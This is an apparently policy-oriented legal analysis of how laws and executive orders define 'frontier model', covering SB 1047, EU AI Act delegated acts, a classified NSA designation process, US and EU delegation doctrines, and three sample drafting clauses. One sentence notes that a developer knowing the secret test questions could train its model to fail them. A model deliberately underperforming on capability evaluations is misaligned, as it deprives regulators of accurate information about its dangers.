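SB 1047 would have let California's Government Operations Agency raise or lower the definition's compute threshold, and its separate threshold for fine-tuning, from January 2027. As *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* explains, the agency could have changed only these two numbers, so the $100 million cost test would still have excluded cheaper models. If models had become dangerous in some way unrelated to training compute, the legislature would have had to pass a new act to cover them.

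Under SB 1047, if the agency missed its deadline, the original thresholds would stay in force until it adopted a regulation. Every delegation should include a default like this, because without one, a late regulation leaves the law with no threshold. The clause didn't cover what would happen if a court struck down a regulation the agency had adopted. A court would probably revive the default, but a drafter can remove the doubt in a few words.

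#### EU delegated acts

Article 51(3) of the EU AI Act requires the Commission to amend the 10^25 threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art, and to supplement the Act's benchmarks and indicators. The Commission does this through delegated acts, which change or add to less important parts of a law. The systemic-risk tier is meant for models that match the most advanced ones, so the Commission can raise the threshold as the largest training runs grow, or lower it if better methods let smaller models catch up.

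The Commission must first consult experts from the member states. The European Parliament and the Council then have three months to object, and either can extend this period by another three months. An objection from either one blocks the change. They can also revoke the Commission's power, which lasts for five years from August 2024 and renews automatically unless one of them opposes the renewal.

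Congress can't give itself a veto like this one. In *INS v. Chadha* (1983), the Supreme Court struck down a law that let one house of Congress cancel an executive decision, because legislative action has to pass both houses and go to the President. Congress can still overturn an agency's regulation by passing a resolution, but the President can veto it and would usually want to if the regulation came from the current administration.

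### Designation by the director of the NSA

Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, contains no public threshold. The Federal Register text, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), instructs several agencies to develop a classified process for testing the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models and to determine the level at which a model should become a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence agency, makes that determination after consulting other officials.

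This method is the most flexible because the NSA can raise or lower the threshold, or replace the tests, without a public consultation or a vote. The tests measure hacking ability directly instead of using compute as a proxy, so a small, efficient model can qualify. A model whose only dangerous skill was designing pathogens would not qualify, because the order covers only cyber capabilities.

It is somewhat unclear who applies the threshold to a particular model. "Such a determination" most naturally refers to setting the level. A separate clause lets developers ask "the Federal Government" whether a model under development meets the designation, but does not name an agency.

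#### A definition outside the published text

The order also called for a voluntary framework under which developers could give the government access to covered models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. The White House finalized the framework in August but didn't publish it. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reports that the threshold is classified and that officials will share it with developers only "as appropriate".

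People briefed on the framework say it defines a covered frontier model as a closed-source model with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) adds that the framework doesn't clearly define "state of the art" or "national security risk". The order itself doesn't exclude open models. If the report is accurate, officials have narrowed a published definition in a document that the public can't see. A model with excellent hacking skills could leave the category because its developer published the weights, even though publication makes those skills harder to control.

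In October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) still listed the models covered by the framework among the things outsiders could not establish. By then, the White House had unveiled another executive order, on "super intelligence", and an industry accord (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). Anyone relying on the June designation rule should check it against the later order.

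#### Does secrecy matter if the framework is voluntary?

A secret definition would be unacceptable in a law that punished people for breaking it, but the June order imposes no penalty for refusing to take part, and it states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises mandatory licensing. There is also good reason to hide some of the details, because a developer that knew the exact test questions could train its model to fail them.

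Conner argues in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that the framework is voluntary only in name. Ten days after the order, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, which forced the company to withdraw them from the public. Two weeks later, OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request. The centre is a liberal advocacy group critical of the administration, but the events support its main point, because a company that has seen the government force a competitor to withdraw its models will hesitate to decline an invitation to take part.

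Conner concedes that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate, but objects to leaving such decisions to the executive branch alone, with no statute, published criteria or clear route to a court. The order creates no rights that a company can enforce against the government, so a developer that disagrees with a designation can't sue under it.

Tech Policy Press' *Five questions the US government should answer* sensibly suggests that the government could keep technical details of the tests secret but publish the kinds of capability that lead to designation, the standard of evidence and the procedure for deciding. A developer would then know, for example, that finding unknown software flaws counts, but not which flaws the NSA uses in its tests.

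### What US law lets an agency change

An agency that wants to change a binding definition has to follow the rules on how agencies make law, most of which an executive order can avoid if it asks only for voluntary cooperation.

#### Notice and comment

Under the Administrative Procedure Act, a federal agency generally has to publish its proposed change, invite comments, respond to them and publish a final version. The change takes effect at least 30 to 60 days later. *Legal Considerations* puts the time from proposal to final rule at several months to several years. Economically important rules also need a White House review, which typically adds several months.

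The FRONTIER Act requires this procedure for all its regulations. If a change took a year to finalize and another 180 days to take effect, the compute needed for a given capability would fall by a factor of 2.4 to 12 in that time, based on Epoch AI's range for efficiency gains. A regulator should therefore choose a number that will be right when the rule takes effect.

An agency can skip some steps for "good cause", for instance when delay would harm the public. The Commerce Department did this in October 2023 by waiving the usual waiting period for new limits on selling AI chips to China. Congress can also shorten the procedure or set a deadline for the final rule. But public comments can expose mistakes that specialists have missed, and a small developer may have no other way to influence a definition. A legislature could allow the faster procedure only for urgent changes and require the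 agency to take comments afterwards.

#### The "small electric motor" case

An agency also needs the legal authority to define the term. A dispute about electric motors shows what can go wrong when a statute leaves that authority unstated.

A federal energy law required the Department of Energy to set efficiency standards for "small electric motors," but the law's definition of the term left some cases unclear. In 2010 the department issued its own definition, which covered motors of 0.25 to 3 horsepower. A manufacturers' trade association sued, arguing that a motor of more than 1 horsepower wasn't small.

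In 2011 a federal appeals court upheld the department's definition under the *Chevron* doctrine, which required courts to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. The court found the statute ambiguous and the department's reading reasonable, so it didn't need to decide whether that reading was the best one.

The Supreme Court abolished that doctrine in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024). A court now decides for itself what the statute means, and the agency's view counts only as far as it is persuasive. If the motor case arose today, the department could argue that its power to set standards implied a power to define the term. If that argument failed, the court would choose between the two definitions.

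Congress can avoid the problem by expressly giving an agency the power to define a term. *Loper Bright* accepts such delegations, and the court then asks only whether the agency stayed within its power and reasoned properly. The FRONTIER Act expressly lets the Under Secretary increase thresholds and set criteria for substantial modifications. Its rulemaking section gives no express power to decide how developers count training compute. A regulation requiring them to include the compute used to generate private training data would therefore be open to the same attack as the motor definition. One sentence would prevent it:

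> The Under Secretary may by regulation define how developers must calculate the quantity of computing power used to train a model.

An agency without an express power to update a definition can still win in court. In *Bondi v. VanDerStok* (2025), the Supreme Court upheld a regulation that treated some kits for assembling guns at home as "firearms", although Congress had written the statute decades before such kits became common. The agency won because the Court agreed with its reading of the statute, so the case is little help to a regulator whose reading is more debatable.

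*Loper Bright* applies to federal statutes in federal courts, but California's courts have long drawn a similar distinction. In *Yamaha Corp. v. State Board of Equalization* (1998), the state's Supreme Court gave much more weight to rules made under a delegated lawmaking power than to an agency's interpretation of a statute. It is therefore useful for a state law, too, to expressly give an agency the power to define terms.

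#### Limits on broad delegations

Congress could try to avoid every such gap by letting an agency define "frontier model" however it likes. Two constitutional doctrines make that risky.

The nondelegation doctrine bars Congress from giving away its power to legislate. In practice, a statute needs only an "intelligible principle" to guide the agency, and the Supreme Court has struck down federal laws on this ground in only two cases, both in 1935. *Legal Considerations* (2024) warned that the Court might adopt a stricter test, but the Court declined to do so in *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), which upheld a telecommunications fund whose charges an agency sets. The challengers argued that Congress needed to cap the amount, but the Court refused to require a numerical limit. A law on frontier models can therefore let an agency set the threshold without a numerical limit, though the law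 will be much safer from legal challenge if it explains what the threshold is for.

The major questions doctrine is a greater obstacle. Under *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), an agency that claims authority over a matter of great economic or political significance must point to clear authorisation from Congress. *Legal Considerations* describes a hypothetical licensing law that lets the Commerce Department define frontier models by "technical conditions". The department uses a compute threshold for ten years, then switches to a capability test when a new kind of AI achieves dangerous capabilities with little compute. A sceptical court might hold that Congress never clearly authorised a licensing scheme based on such a different and less objective test.

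The major questions doctrine remains active, although the justices disagree about its reach. In *Learning Resources v. Trump* (2026), the Supreme Court held that a power to "regulate" imports in an emergency didn't include a power to impose tariffs. Three of the six justices in the majority relied partly on the doctrine, while the other three thought ordinary interpretation was enough.

A drafter can reduce the risk by naming the changes the agency might need to make. "The agency may define the term by training compute, by tests of capability, or by both" is much harder to challenge than "the agency may update the technical conditions".

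### What EU law lets the Commission change

The EU treaties allow the legislature to delegate only "non-essential elements" of a law, and the law must define the objectives, content, scope and duration of the delegated power. In *Parliament v Council* (2012), a case about patrols at sea borders, the Court of Justice held that provisions requiring political choices are essential and belong in the legislation itself.

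Moving the AI Act's threshold from 10^25 to 3 × 10^25 should pass this test, since the standard of high-impact capabilities would stay the same. A threshold of 10^21 would be much more likely to fail, because thousands of ordinary models would then be presumed to match the best in the world, which amounts to replacing the standard.

The Commission also has to respect the difference between amending a law and supplementing it. In *Parliament v Commission* (2016), the Court annulled a delegated act because the Commission had inserted new text into a regulation when it had power only to supplement it. Article 51(3) lets the Commission amend thresholds but only supplement benchmarks and indicators. It could therefore add a cybersecurity benchmark in a separate act. Abolishing the compute presumption and relying on benchmarks alone would probably need new legislation.

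A technical measure can also fail because it doesn't test the property the law is meant to address. In *Dyson v Commission* (2018), the EU's General Court annulled the energy labelling rules for vacuum cleaners because they relied on performance tests with an empty dust container, while the parent directive required information about energy consumption in use. By the same reasoning, a benchmark of school examination questions would be a doubtful way to identify models with high-impact capabilities.

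EU courts can also annul a delegated act because of how the evidence behind it was assessed. In August 2025 the Court of Justice upheld the annulment of one that had classified certain titanium dioxide powders as a suspected cause of cancer. The expert committee behind the classification hadn't considered all the relevant factors when it assessed a key study. If the Commission lowers the AI threshold because of estimated efficiency gains, it will need to explain why it chose one estimate from a very wide range.

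### Three sample clauses

A drafter has to choose between these trade-offs in the text itself. The first clause keeps every change in the legislature's hands:

> **Fixed number.** "Frontier model" means a foundation model trained using more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations.

The second lets an agency move the number within limits:

> **Capped delegation.** The agency may by regulation replace this number with another, no lower than 10^25 and no higher than 10^27, if it finds that the new number better identifies models that could cause a harm listed in section X.

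The third borrows its structure from Executive Order 14110 and SB 1047, which both used a number until an agency adopted something better:

> **Capability test with a default compute threshold.** "Frontier model" means a foundation model that can perform a task listed in section X at a level the agency sets by regulation. While no such regulation is in force, for any reason, the term means a foundation model trained using more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations.

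They respond differently to the same events.

| Event | Fixed number | Capped delegation | Capability test with default |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency improves tenfold | New act needed | Agency can lower the number to 10^25 | Test still works |
| Efficiency improves a hundredfold | New act needed | New act needed | Test still works |
| Compute stops predicting danger | New act needed | New act needed | Test still works |
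| A court strikes down the regulation | Not applicable | 10^26 applies again | 10^26 applies |
| An official wants to target one company | Almost no room | Little room | More room |

A fixed number gives developers the most certainty about their legal position and gives the legislature full control, but the law will cover the wrong models unless legislators update it regularly. They could schedule reductions in advance, for example by lowering the threshold to 60% of its previous level every January. This rate is close to the slower estimates of efficiency gains and would bring a threshold of 10^26 down to about 1.3 × 10^25 after four years. Developers could still calculate the threshold for any future year. But if efficiency improved at the fastest estimated rate, the threshold would be about a hundred times too high after those four years.

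Capped delegation makes the law somewhat less certain, because a company planning a training run of 3 × 10^25 operations can't be sure that the law won't apply by the time it finishes. The agency should therefore exempt training that began before it changed the threshold, or at least give developers time to comply. Democratic control remains fairly strong, because the legislature has chosen the range and the purpose, and an official can't easily target one developer with a threshold that applies to all of them. If efficiency improves quickly, the threshold could reach its lower limit within a year and a half, and the legislature would then have to decide whether to extend the agency's power.

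The capability test follows the danger most closely but has the greatest drawbacks. A capability test can't support duties that start during training. The agency also determines which companies the law covers when it chooses the tests and pass marks, and few legislators will be able to check those choices. If the act lists the dangerous tasks, the legislature keeps the main political decision. The agency can then keep individual test questions secret, but it should publish the pass mark and its reasons for each finding that a model meets it. The developer should be able to challenge that finding in court.
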